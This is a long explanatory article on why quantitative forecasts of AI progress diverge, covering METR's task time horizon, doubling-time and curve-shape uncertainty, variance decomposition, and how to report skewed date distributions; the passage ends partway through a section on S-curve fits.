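# Why Long-Range AI Forecasts from Different Models Diverge, and How to Report the Spread

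## What model-based AI forecasts predict and what makes them uncertain

Model-based AI forecasting uses explicit equations, rather than judgement alone, to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given ability or how much it will change the economy. A forecaster picks the quantities that seem to drive progress, such as computing power, research effort or past test results, writes down how they relate to the outcome, and runs the calculation forward. Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people do.

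Forecasts made in 2026 for roughly this milestone range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century. Tao Lin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that he expects "broadly superhuman" AI at about the end of 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. The AI Futures Project, a research group that had published a detailed scenario of AGI arriving in 2027, reviewed its predictions in February 2026. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected and moved its forecast to between 2029 and 2032. A standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) gives much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median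 expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, names 2050 as the middle date. The superforecasters' middle date is 2047.

Forecasts from explicit models vary as widely as the judgements of Lin and the panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, places the central estimates of models based on computing power in the 2030s. An older comparison by the research institute Epoch AI, with figures from about 2022, lists models with medians from 2052 to beyond the year 3000.

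### The families of model

The simplest method is curve fitting. The forecaster plots some measure of AI ability against time, fits a line to past results and finds the date when the line crosses a chosen level. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI output on thousands of text-based job tasks. They project that, if recent trends persist, the best models will complete most such tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

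Other forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a system with human-level abilities, and when somebody could afford it. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model bases the required amount on biology. Its low estimate is the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, and its high estimate is all the computation in the evolution of the brain. According to Epoch AI, these anchors span about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations, so the forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster weights them.

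Models built on historical base rates use little information about the technology itself. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model counts each past year of AI research as a failed trial. It then estimates the chance of success in future years with a generalised form of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that turns a record of successes and failures into a probability for the next trial. Decades of failure keep that chance low, and the median forecast date is after 2100.

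Simulations of AI-assisted research add a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. At each time step, the current systems raise the rate of progress. Forecasters disagree about how strong the loop will be. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that, in the next few years, AI could advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%.

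Economic growth models use equations in which labour, capital and technology produce output, and AI takes over part of the labour or research. They usually project output or wages over time and don't give dates for AI milestones. The pace of AI progress is often one of the model's assumptions.

### The task time horizon

Several of these families now rely on one measurement, the task time horizon, from the AI evaluation organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% task time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve passes through 50%. The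 80% horizon is read from the same curve at 80% and is always shorter.

In December 2025, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes. This does not mean that the model can work unattended for that long, as it usually finishes much faster than a person would. The figure also does not apply to other kinds of work. One of the main authors at METR notes that the horizon for visual computer use is 40 to 100 times shorter.

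The doubling time measures how fast the horizon grows. The METR author estimates it at six to seven months over the long run, but in the nine months after METR introduced the measure, the horizon grew about sixfold, or one doubling every three and a half months. A forecaster who starts at 4 hours 49 minutes and assumes a doubling time of seven months expects a horizon of about 9 hours 40 minutes after seven months and about 19 hours after fourteen.

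### Four sources of uncertainty

Suppose that this forecaster, in December 2025, wants to know when the 50% task time horizon will reach 167 hours, one month of full-time work. The calculation is short:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(167 ÷ 4.82) ≈ 7 × 5.1 ≈ 36

The answer is late 2028. Each of the four things that could make it wrong calls for a different remedy.

**Random variation** is the scatter that would remain even if the equation and its numbers were right. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, mostly because a different sample of hard tasks would have given a different result. Starting from the bottom of that interval moves the forecast to autumn 2029, and starting from the top moves it to September 2027. A trend fitted through many models averages out much of this variation, which is why the METR author trusts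 the slope more than any single measurement. More tasks would also reduce the variation, and they are needed to check the forecast. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite, so nobody could yet confirm a horizon of 167 hours.

**Parameter uncertainty** is uncertainty about the numbers in the equation. If the doubling time is three and a half months instead of seven, the same formula gives mid-2027. Both values come from METR's data, and the forecaster has to decide whether the recent, faster pace will last.

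**Structural uncertainty** is uncertainty about the form of the equation itself. The formula above assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before (mild superexponential growth), the date would move from December to about May 2028. According to the METR author, a single setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how superexponential the growth is, can move the forecast for the first "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it. This setting is formally a parameter, so including it in the equation turns a structural question into a parameter question, but only for the curve shapes the setting can produce.

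**Scenario uncertainty** comes from choices and events outside the model. In the interview already mentioned, Lin urged AI companies to cut the pace of their research to about a quarter of the current rate. If they did, and the horizon's growth slowed in proportion, the same increase would take about twelve years instead of the three the forecaster allowed. Benchmark data cannot settle whether companies or governments will slow research, so forecasters should state the forecast as conditional on a scenario.

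Where the boundary of the model lies depends on who is forecasting. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that surveyed economists, technology workers and professional forecasters thought the fastest scenarios of AI progress could bring GDP growth not seen since the Second World War. The pace of AI progress is an outside condition in that question, but it is what someone forecasting the task time horizon is trying to predict.

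### What a single date stands for

Running a model many times with different inputs produces a distribution of dates, and there are several ways to reduce it to a single date. These methods give the same date when the distribution is symmetrical. Distributions of AI arrival dates rarely are, because a future event cannot happen before today but can happen very late.

A toy model shows how much this can matter. In it, two obstacles must be overcome one after the other, starting in 2026, to reach a milestone. The first takes 1, 2 or 6 years and the second takes 1, 2 or 18, all equally likely and independent of each other. The nine possible combinations put the milestone in 2028, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2033, 2034, 2045, 2046 and 2050.

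The mode, the most likely single date, is 2029. The median, with as many dates before it as after it, is 2033. The mean is 2036, because the three late dates pull it up. A modeller may instead set each obstacle to its median of 2 years and report the output at median parameters, which is 2030. All four dates are correct summaries of the same model, but they differ by up to seven years. A newspaper that reports a mode as though it were a median makes the forecaster look more confident of an early date than he or she is. The mean makes an early date look less likely than it is in the model, where four of the nine dates fall by 2030.

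The output at median parameters deserves particular suspicion because it can be mistaken for the median output. Here it is three years earlier than the actual median, because either obstacle alone can cause a long delay and setting both to their medians leaves out both delays.

Published forecasts have a long tail of late dates. Epoch AI gives the 10%, 50% and 90% dates of Cotra's original model as 2031, 2052 and some time after 2100. The long tail does not reduce the 10% chance of reaching the milestone before 2031. The mean is of little use for such skewed distributions, and it is not finite if some runs never reach the milestone.

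Conditions attached to a median also change its meaning. The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the chance of AGI is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, which are approximate because the calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's view. The date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, later than the conditional median.

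### Fixing the target

Two forecasts can be compared only if they are about the same event, and an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts shows how much the choice of event matters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report asking some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation ("full automation of labour"). They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. They then fitted a probability curve to each person's replies, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

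The gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to take over every occupation at once or soon afterwards. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, and that respondents to the other question had first considered several specific jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. The 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away when people named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year.

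The gap has persisted through every round of the survey:

| Survey round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which was published in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. Its dates come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Although 2042 is the newest figure in the series, it reflects opinions from before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

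Reporting only the earlier date leaves out half of the result. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, combines both questions, pools by the median instead of the average, and arrives at 2073. It is debatable whether the two questions belong together. Even specialists blur them. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to leave deployment aside.

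Forecasts differ by more than their targets can explain. Lin's "broadly superhuman" AI has to match or beat the best human expert in almost every field. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to beat only the 90th-percentile professional, though in every mainly non-physical occupation and on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour and to the satisfaction of most of the panel. Lin's definition requires more skill, yet Lin's date is more than twenty years earlier. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

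## Why forecasts move apart as they reach further ahead

Forecasters who agree on the target and the past data can still make very different forecasts. The gap usually grows with lead time, which is how far ahead a forecast reaches. Some of the gap comes from uncertainty within each model and some from differences between models. These two sources behave differently as lead time grows, so it helps to separate them.

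### Uncertainty within models and between them

Suppose a forecaster has several models and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Let Y be the quantity to forecast and M the model. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, divides the uncertainty about Y in two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

total variance = average variance within models + variance between their means

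Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The forecaster calculates the within-model term by treating each model as correct in turn, finding the variance of its forecast, and averaging these variances. This term includes random variation and parameter uncertainty. The between-model term is the variance of the models' mean forecasts. It measures structural uncertainty, but only as far as the chosen models represent it.

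For example, one of two equally weighted models might predict that a quantity will double four times and the other that it will double eight times, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. The within-model term is 1. The means are each two doublings from their average of six, so the between-model term is 4. The total variance is 5, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 doublings. A forecaster who used only one of the models would have reported a standard deviation of 1.

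Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, recommended using this sum to audit any forecast. He objected that analysts search the data for one best model and then proceed as if it were known to be right, which sets the between-model term to zero. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, point out that the term can vanish either because one model has all the weight or because all the models with any weight make the same prediction. A zero is reassuring only in the second case. Dustin and Clarke also show that the same total can be divided in many ways, depending on which quantities the analyst holds fixed at each step, so a statement such as "40% of the uncertainty is model uncertainty" applies only to the division the analyst chose.

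Draper's main example is the price of oil. In 1980 a group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios. Under the group's reference scenario, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the differences between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper later gave weight to all twelve scenarios and added an allowance for error within each model, which raised the standard deviation from about $8 to about $30. Roughly 40% of the variance came from the scenarios, 40% from the models and 20% from error within them. These shares depend partly on Draper's choices, because he set the scenario weights and the group had never estimated the error within its models. Even his wider distribution gave a price below $14 only about a 1% chance.

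The total variance grows with lead time when models agree where there are data and disagree where there are none, but the law of total variance doesn't guarantee it. Draper's other example shows this growth with temperature in place of time. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers had to judge how the rubber O-rings in its booster joints would behave at 31°F, though no shuttle had launched below 53°F. Draper fitted six statistical models to data from the 23 earlier flights. Five of them gave almost identical curves over the temperatures already flown, but at 31°F the same five gave average probabilities of O-ring erosion in a joint ranging from 54% to 97%.

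Differences between the models made up about 30% of the total variance at 31°F, and the total was twice the variance from the most obvious single model. The extra uncertainty made the launch look less safe, because it put even more of the probability above any failure risk that the engineers could have accepted.

### How errors grow on a logarithmic scale

Many of the quantities in AI forecasting grow by multiplication, so it is easiest to count doublings. Let L(t) be the base-2 logarithm of the task time horizon t months from now. Over a short enough period, any smooth curve is close to

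L(t) = a + g·t + ½·c·t²

where a is the starting level, g is the growth rate in doublings per month, and c is the curvature, meaning how much the growth rate itself changes each month. If the forecaster has these three numbers wrong by Δa, Δg and Δc, the error in the forecast is

error in doublings = Δa + Δg·t + ½·Δc·t²

An error in the starting level stays the same size at every lead time, an error in the growth rate grows in proportion to lead time, and an error in curvature grows with the square of lead time. All three are errors in an exponent, so a forecast that is off by three doublings gives a number of hours that is off by a factor of eight.

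METR's data contain errors that affect the level of the measured horizons as well as their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the measured horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

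A level error of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings. If the true doubling time is four months, this error shifts the date of any milestone by almost five months, however distant the milestone is. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date by only 0.4 months per doubling, so its effect is smaller until the milestone is twelve doublings away. The author could not test whether METR's more skilled professionals timed the harder tasks. If they did, the doubling time itself could be off.

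Choosing the wrong trend can cause a growth-rate error much larger than 10%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four in 2024. The two rates differ by 1/4 − 1/7, or 0.107 doublings per month. Forecasts using these rates are 1.3 doublings apart after 12 months, a factor of 2.4, and 3.9 doublings apart after 36 months, a factor of 14.

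Suppose instead that the forecaster has the right growth rate today but misses that it is rising by 0.005 doublings per month every month. After 12 months the error is 0.36 doublings, which would be hard to notice. After 36 months it is 3.2 doublings, nine times as much. After about 43 months, it is larger than the growth-rate error.

Errors also compound when a forecaster multiplies several growth factors. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, estimates the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth a year. But it also cites an estimate of 6 times a year for algorithms. Using 6 instead of 3 doubles the forecast after one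 year and multiplies it by about 1,000 after ten.

### Five curves from one starting point

An example shows how these errors combine. Suppose the 50% task time horizon is 16 hours now and the milestone is 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work. The horizon must double seven times to reach it, since 16 × 2⁷ = 2,048. The 16-hour figure is illustrative, not a current measurement. In METR's newer evaluations, published in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

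Five forecasters extend the trend in different ways:

- The four-month curve doubles every 4 months.
- The seven-month curve doubles every 7 months.
- The speeding-up curve takes 4 months over its first doubling and 10% less time over each one after that.
- The slowing curve also takes 4 months over its first doubling, but 25% more time over each one after that.
- The capped curve starts out almost like the four-month curve and then bends into an S-shape, levelling off at 1,024 hours.

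| Curve | Months to 2,048 hours | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month | 28 | 128 hours | 8,192 hours |
| Seven-month | 49 | 53 hours | 565 hours |
| Speeding-up | 21 | 167 hours | 61 million hours |
| Slowing | 60 | 91 hours | 623 hours |
| Capped | never | 115 hours | 912 hours |
| Highest ÷ lowest, first four curves | | about 3 | about 107,000 |

After a year, the highest of the first four curves is only about three times the lowest. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone covered a factor of eleven, so one measurement that imprecise could not distinguish the curves. The gap between the speeding-up and seven-month curves takes about 19 months to reach a factor of eleven, and by then the speeding-up curve is only two months from the milestone. Measurements of many models would distinguish the curves sooner, but a forecaster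 who waits for the data may learn very late which curve fits.

The capped and four-month curves are even harder to distinguish. After 12 months they differ by 13 hours out of about 120, yet the four-month curve reaches the milestone 16 months later and the capped curve never does.

The ranking of the curves also changes with lead time. The slowing curve is ahead of the seven-month curve for about the first 38 months and behind it after that. A forecaster who follows the slowing curve will look more optimistic for three years than one who follows the seven-month curve, but expects the milestone almost a year later.

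The law of total variance can be applied to the first four curves in the table, weighted equally, with their forecasts measured in doublings. The variance between the curves is 0.39 at 12 months and 47 at 36 months. If each forecast also has a standard deviation of one doubling around its own curve at both dates, differences between the curves account for 28% of the total variance at 12 months and 98% at 36 months. Within-model uncertainty would probably grow too, but even if its standard deviation tripled to three doublings, differences between the curves would still account for 84% of the variance at 36 months.

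Most of that growth comes from the accelerating curve. Without it, the variance among the remaining three curves rises about elevenfold over the two years instead of 120-fold. Whether a curve is included, and how much weight it gets, can therefore matter more than any refinement of the others.

The disagreement looks far smaller in dates than in hours. The first four curves reach 2,048 hours between 21 and 60 months from now, a factor of about three, but their values at 36 months differ by a factor of about 107,000. When curves are steep, a large gap in hours can correspond to a modest gap in dates. Reports of how far forecasts differ should state whether the difference is in dates or in hours.

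Adding curves can also make an early arrival more likely, rather than only pushing the forecast later. A forecaster who believes only the seven-month curve expects the milestone after 49 months. If the forecaster then gives all five curves equal weight, the median is still 49 months, because two curves reach the milestone earlier and two reach it later or never. But the chance of reaching it within 30 months rises from zero to 40%.

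### Why the speeding-up curve reaches infinity

The 61 million hours in the table is about 30,000 years of full-time work. It results from a small assumption about how long each doubling takes, and the curve reaches even stranger values soon afterwards.

The speeding-up curve's first doubling takes 4 months, its second 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 months, its third 4 × 0.9² = 3.24 months, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

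T = 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹)

The bracket is a geometric series, in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. Call its sum S. Multiplying every term by 0.9 shifts the whole series along by one place, so subtracting 0.9·S from S cancels everything except the first term of the original and the last term of the shifted copy:

S − 0.9·S = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

S = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

T = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

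For seven doublings, 0.9⁷ is 0.478 and T is 20.9 months. As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and T approaches 40 months but never reaches it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the first 40 months, and the curve goes to infinity at month 40. It would pass a million hours after about 33 months, while the four-month curve would take 64 months.

More generally, the time until the curve reaches infinity is the length of the first doubling divided by the fraction by which each doubling shortens. Here that is 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. With a shortening of 5% it would be 80 months, and with 15% about 27. The milestone date is much less sensitive to the shortening. The curve reaches 2,048 hours after 24 months at 5%, and after 18 months at 15%. A forecaster can therefore be quite unsure about the shortening and still give a useful date for a nearby milestone, as long as doublings do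 shorten.

Solving the equation for the horizon itself gives

H(t) = 16 ÷ (1 − t/40)^6.58

This is hyperbolic growth, which means that the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The horizon H increases at a speed proportional to H^1.15, compared with H^1 in exponential growth and H^0.68 in the slowing curve, where the horizon grows roughly as the cube of time. Any exponent above 1 makes the horizon reach infinity at a finite date, which doesn't happen at 1 or below. Whether the curve has such a date therefore depends on a small difference in an exponent that is hard to measure.

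No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop applying at some point before month 40, but it can't be used to work out when. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect friction in finite systems to slow growth long before the singularity and bend it into an S-shape. They say nobody knows at what point this will happen for AI that automates AI research, because that process has only just begun.

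Forecasters who use such a curve, as the AI Futures Project did in its *AI 2027* scenario, need to state the range over which they trust it. The forecast may hold up if the milestone falls well before the date when the curve reaches infinity, even though the equation later breaks down, but if the milestone falls close to that date, its forecast date is mostly a product of the equation.

### What climate models show about lead time

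Climate scientists have measured how the sources of uncertainty change with lead time, using independently built models run under the same conditions. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) used 45 temperature forecasts for the twenty-first century, one from each of 15 global climate models under high, medium and low greenhouse-gas emissions.

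They fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and treated the wiggles around it as internal variability, the natural fluctuation of the climate. For model uncertainty, they calculated the variance between the 15 smooth curves within each scenario and averaged it over the scenarios. For scenario uncertainty, they averaged the models within each scenario and took the variance between the three averages. They added the three components to get the total uncertainty, which assumes that the components do not interact.

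The balance between the sources shifts from decade to decade:

| Decade ahead | Main sources of uncertainty in regional temperature |
|---|---|
| First | Internal variability makes up 40% to 60% in most regions, and model uncertainty most of the rest |
| Fourth | Model uncertainty is the largest source almost everywhere, and more than 70% at high latitudes |
| Ninth | Scenario uncertainty is the largest over much of the globe, but model uncertainty still leads at high latitudes |

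Hawkins and Sutton hold internal variability constant over the century, and its share of the total uncertainty falls because the other two sources grow. Scenario uncertainty contributes very little for the first 30 years or so, because the climate responds slowly to a change in emissions.

AI forecasts probably have no such delay, as choices made outside the model can dominate within a year. If the research slowdown that Tao Lin urged cut growth on the four-month curve to a quarter of its rate, the horizon would double every 16 months and reach 27 hours after a year instead of 128.

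In the climate study, total uncertainty about temperature grew throughout the century, but relative uncertainty fell at first, so more distant forecasts are not always worse. Hawkins and Sutton divided the uncertainty by the expected warming since 2000 and found that, for global temperature, the ratio was smallest about 40 years ahead. In the near term, the expected warming is small and natural fluctuations can hide it. Over the following decades, the warming grows faster than the disagreement between models, until the scenarios separate and the ratio rises again. For the British Isles, measured against the 1971 to 2000 average, the minimum came at around 65 years. Using that earlier baseline for global temperature made the minimum much less pronounced, so part of the effect depends on the choice of baseline.

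The same thing can happen with an AI trend. Suppose that the errors in level, growth rate and curvature are independent, with standard deviations σₐ, σ_g and σ_c. Dividing the combined error by the expected number of doublings, g·t, gives

relative uncertainty = √(σₐ²/t² + σ_g² + ¼·σ_c²·t²) ÷ g

As lead time increases, the level term falls, the growth-rate term stays constant and the curvature term rises. The ratio of uncertainty to predicted progress is smallest at t = √(2σₐ/σ_c). For an illustrative level error of one doubling and curvature error of 0.005 doublings per month per month, that is 20 months. A forecast for next month would then be less certain, relative to the progress it predicts, than a forecast for the year after next. The uncertainty in doublings would still increase from the first month on, and the uncertainty in hours would increase even more.

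Hawkins and Sutton caution that they measured the spread of the forecasts, not their errors. They chose the 15 models based on what data were available, and those models did not appear to cover the full range consistent with past observations. The three emissions scenarios were also only a sample. They think each of their estimates is probably a lower limit.

How an analyst prepares the data also affects the shares of variance. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) applies the law of total variance to a set of climate models after subtracting each model's average over time. This sets the variance between the models' averages to zero, and the remaining disagreement between models appears in a term for how each one changes over time.

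### When the spread need not grow

The spread between forecasts can stop growing if the quantity being forecast has a limit, if something pulls it back towards a stable level, or if the errors are random and cancel out. AI forecasts meet some of these conditions, but not always on the scale that matters.

A success rate on a fixed test cannot exceed 100%, so forecasts that rise toward that limit eventually move closer together. If two forecasters start from a rate of 50%, and one expects the odds of success to multiply by 2.7 each year while the other expects 1.65, their forecasts are 15 percentage points apart after two years, at 88% and 73%. The gap is 10 points after four years and less than 2 after eight. The success rates that Mertens and colleagues project for 2030 are high enough for this limit to narrow the range.

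But the ceiling is specific to the test. The two forecasters' odds keep moving apart at the same proportional rate, and they will disagree again once someone writes a harder test. The task time horizon has no built-in limit. A cap like the 1,024 hours in the example narrows the spread only between forecasters who accept it, and those who don't will also disagree about whether the cap exists.

A restoring force is anything that pushes a quantity back when it strays from a stable level or path. Let x be the distance from that path. Each month, a fraction φ of the distance carries over and a random shock with standard deviation σ adds to it:

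x next month = φ·x + shock

The spread of x depends on φ, even when the monthly shocks are the same size. If φ is 0.8, a fifth of any deviation disappears each month, and the standard deviation of x levels off at about 1.7σ within the first year. If φ is 1, deviations do not shrink, and the standard deviation is 3.5σ after 12 months and 6σ after 36. If φ is 1.1, deviations grow by a tenth each month, and the standard deviation is 6.5σ after 12 months and 67σ after 36.

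Global temperature has a restoring force, because a warmer planet loses more heat to space. In AI, rising costs or shortages of chips and data could act as one. AI-assisted research has the opposite effect, because a lead in capability speeds up the research that extends it. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between the two effects and note that the difference between their rates is hard to measure early on. They conclude that under exponential or hyperbolic growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", so a mean or median may be of little use for decisions. They recommend using several quantitative models and revising them often.

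Random errors cancel only if they are independent. Suppose the horizon grows by an average of 0.25 doublings a month, with independent monthly variation that has a standard deviation of 0.25 doublings. After 12 months, the expected growth is 3 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.87, or 29% of the expected change. After 36 months, the expected growth is 9 doublings with a standard deviation of 1.5, or 17%. The absolute error grows only with the square root of lead time, so the relative error falls. Hawkins and Sutton rely on the same effect when they use ten-year averages, which remove most of the year-to-year fluctuation in temperature.

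This condition holds for much of the scatter between individual AI models. It fails for a wrong growth rate, which pushes the forecast in the same direction every month, and for a systematic error in METR's human times, which would affect every measurement alike.

Whether AI progress has a strong restoring force is the hardest of these questions to answer from current data. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress over the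 next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches a much less dramatic conclusion from OpenAI's internal data. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can grade, while real work is messier.

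The two findings can both be true, since METR's estimate also concerns tasks that are easy to check. Neither helps much in choosing between the curves at 36 months. Naam's comparison covers four months at one company, and METR's view of possible obstacles extends only one year ahead, roughly when the five curves begin to separate.

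## Fitting different curves to the same AI performance data

The five curves in the last example used an invented starting point. Researchers have fitted similar curves to METR's real results, and several shapes match the past data about equally well but lead to very different forecast dates.

### Four curves with almost the same score

To estimate its trend, METR calculates a task time horizon for each AI model, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons against release dates. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so METR assumes exponential growth when it calculates its headline doubling time.

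In early 2026 a contributor to LessWrong published a Bayesian reanalysis that joined the two steps and tried other shapes. (Bayesian methods start from prior assumptions about the unknown numbers and update them with data.) The reanalysis used an item-response model, a standard tool of educational testing since the 1960s. In an exam, each student has an ability, and each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. The statistician estimates all of these together from the right and wrong answers. Here the AI models take the place of the students, and METR's tasks the place of the questions:

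chance of success = logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

The author assumed that difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, but allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. They differed so much that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

The shape of the trend enters through ability, which the author let depend on release date in four ways:

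- On the linear curve, the horizon doubles at constant intervals, as in METR's own trend.
- On the quadratic curve, growth is superexponential.
- The power-law curve can speed up or slow down, and in the fit it sped up.
- The saturating curve levels off.

To compare the four curves, the author scored each one by leaving out one result at a time, predicting it from the rest, and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities predicted for the actual results. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.067 for all four curves.

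The dates are much further apart. The saturating curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month. The author also estimated when the 80% horizon would reach 125 years, a threshold from the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Giving the two accelerating curves equal weight, the author got an average date of about April 2031. By the same definition, the best AI models of December 2025 had an 80% horizon of roughly six minutes. If that doubled every four months, it would reach 125 years in 2033.

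Those dates are for a random task of the given length. For a task of average difficulty for its length, the accelerating curves give June 2030. The two definitions agree at 50% success but not at 80%, because there an unusually easy task can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while an unusually hard one can lower it by up to 80. Switching definitions changes the 80% horizon about tenfold but moves the date by only ten months, whereas switching to the saturating curve removes the date almost entirely.

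Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, objected that the reanalysis used only the newer version of METR's data. METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and he expected most of the alternative curves to fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that a linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period.

The author then refitted all four curves to the combined data, which brought their scores to within about 3 points of each other. With the older AI models included, the trend has a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well. Kwa's argument is sound if one process produced the whole record, because a longer record then constrains the curve more tightly. But if the pace changed in 2024, the early years are mostly evidence about the old pace. The author could have tested for such a change by fitting a line with a bend in it, but did not.

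The scoring method also makes it hard to tell the curves apart. Leaving out one result hardly tests the curve, because the AI model's results on many other tasks still determine its ability estimate, which can lie above or below the curve. Fitting each curve without the newest AI models and then comparing its predictions with their results would be a harder test.

### An S-curve that has already met later data

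In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to data on the 15 AI models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per month peaks, was 6 June 2025. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had also considered a sigmoid but placed the inflection point far in the future.

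Ge and colleagues suggest a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. They split an AI model's ability into two parts, the base model and the "reasoning" that developers have added since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, by training models to work through a problem step by step:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

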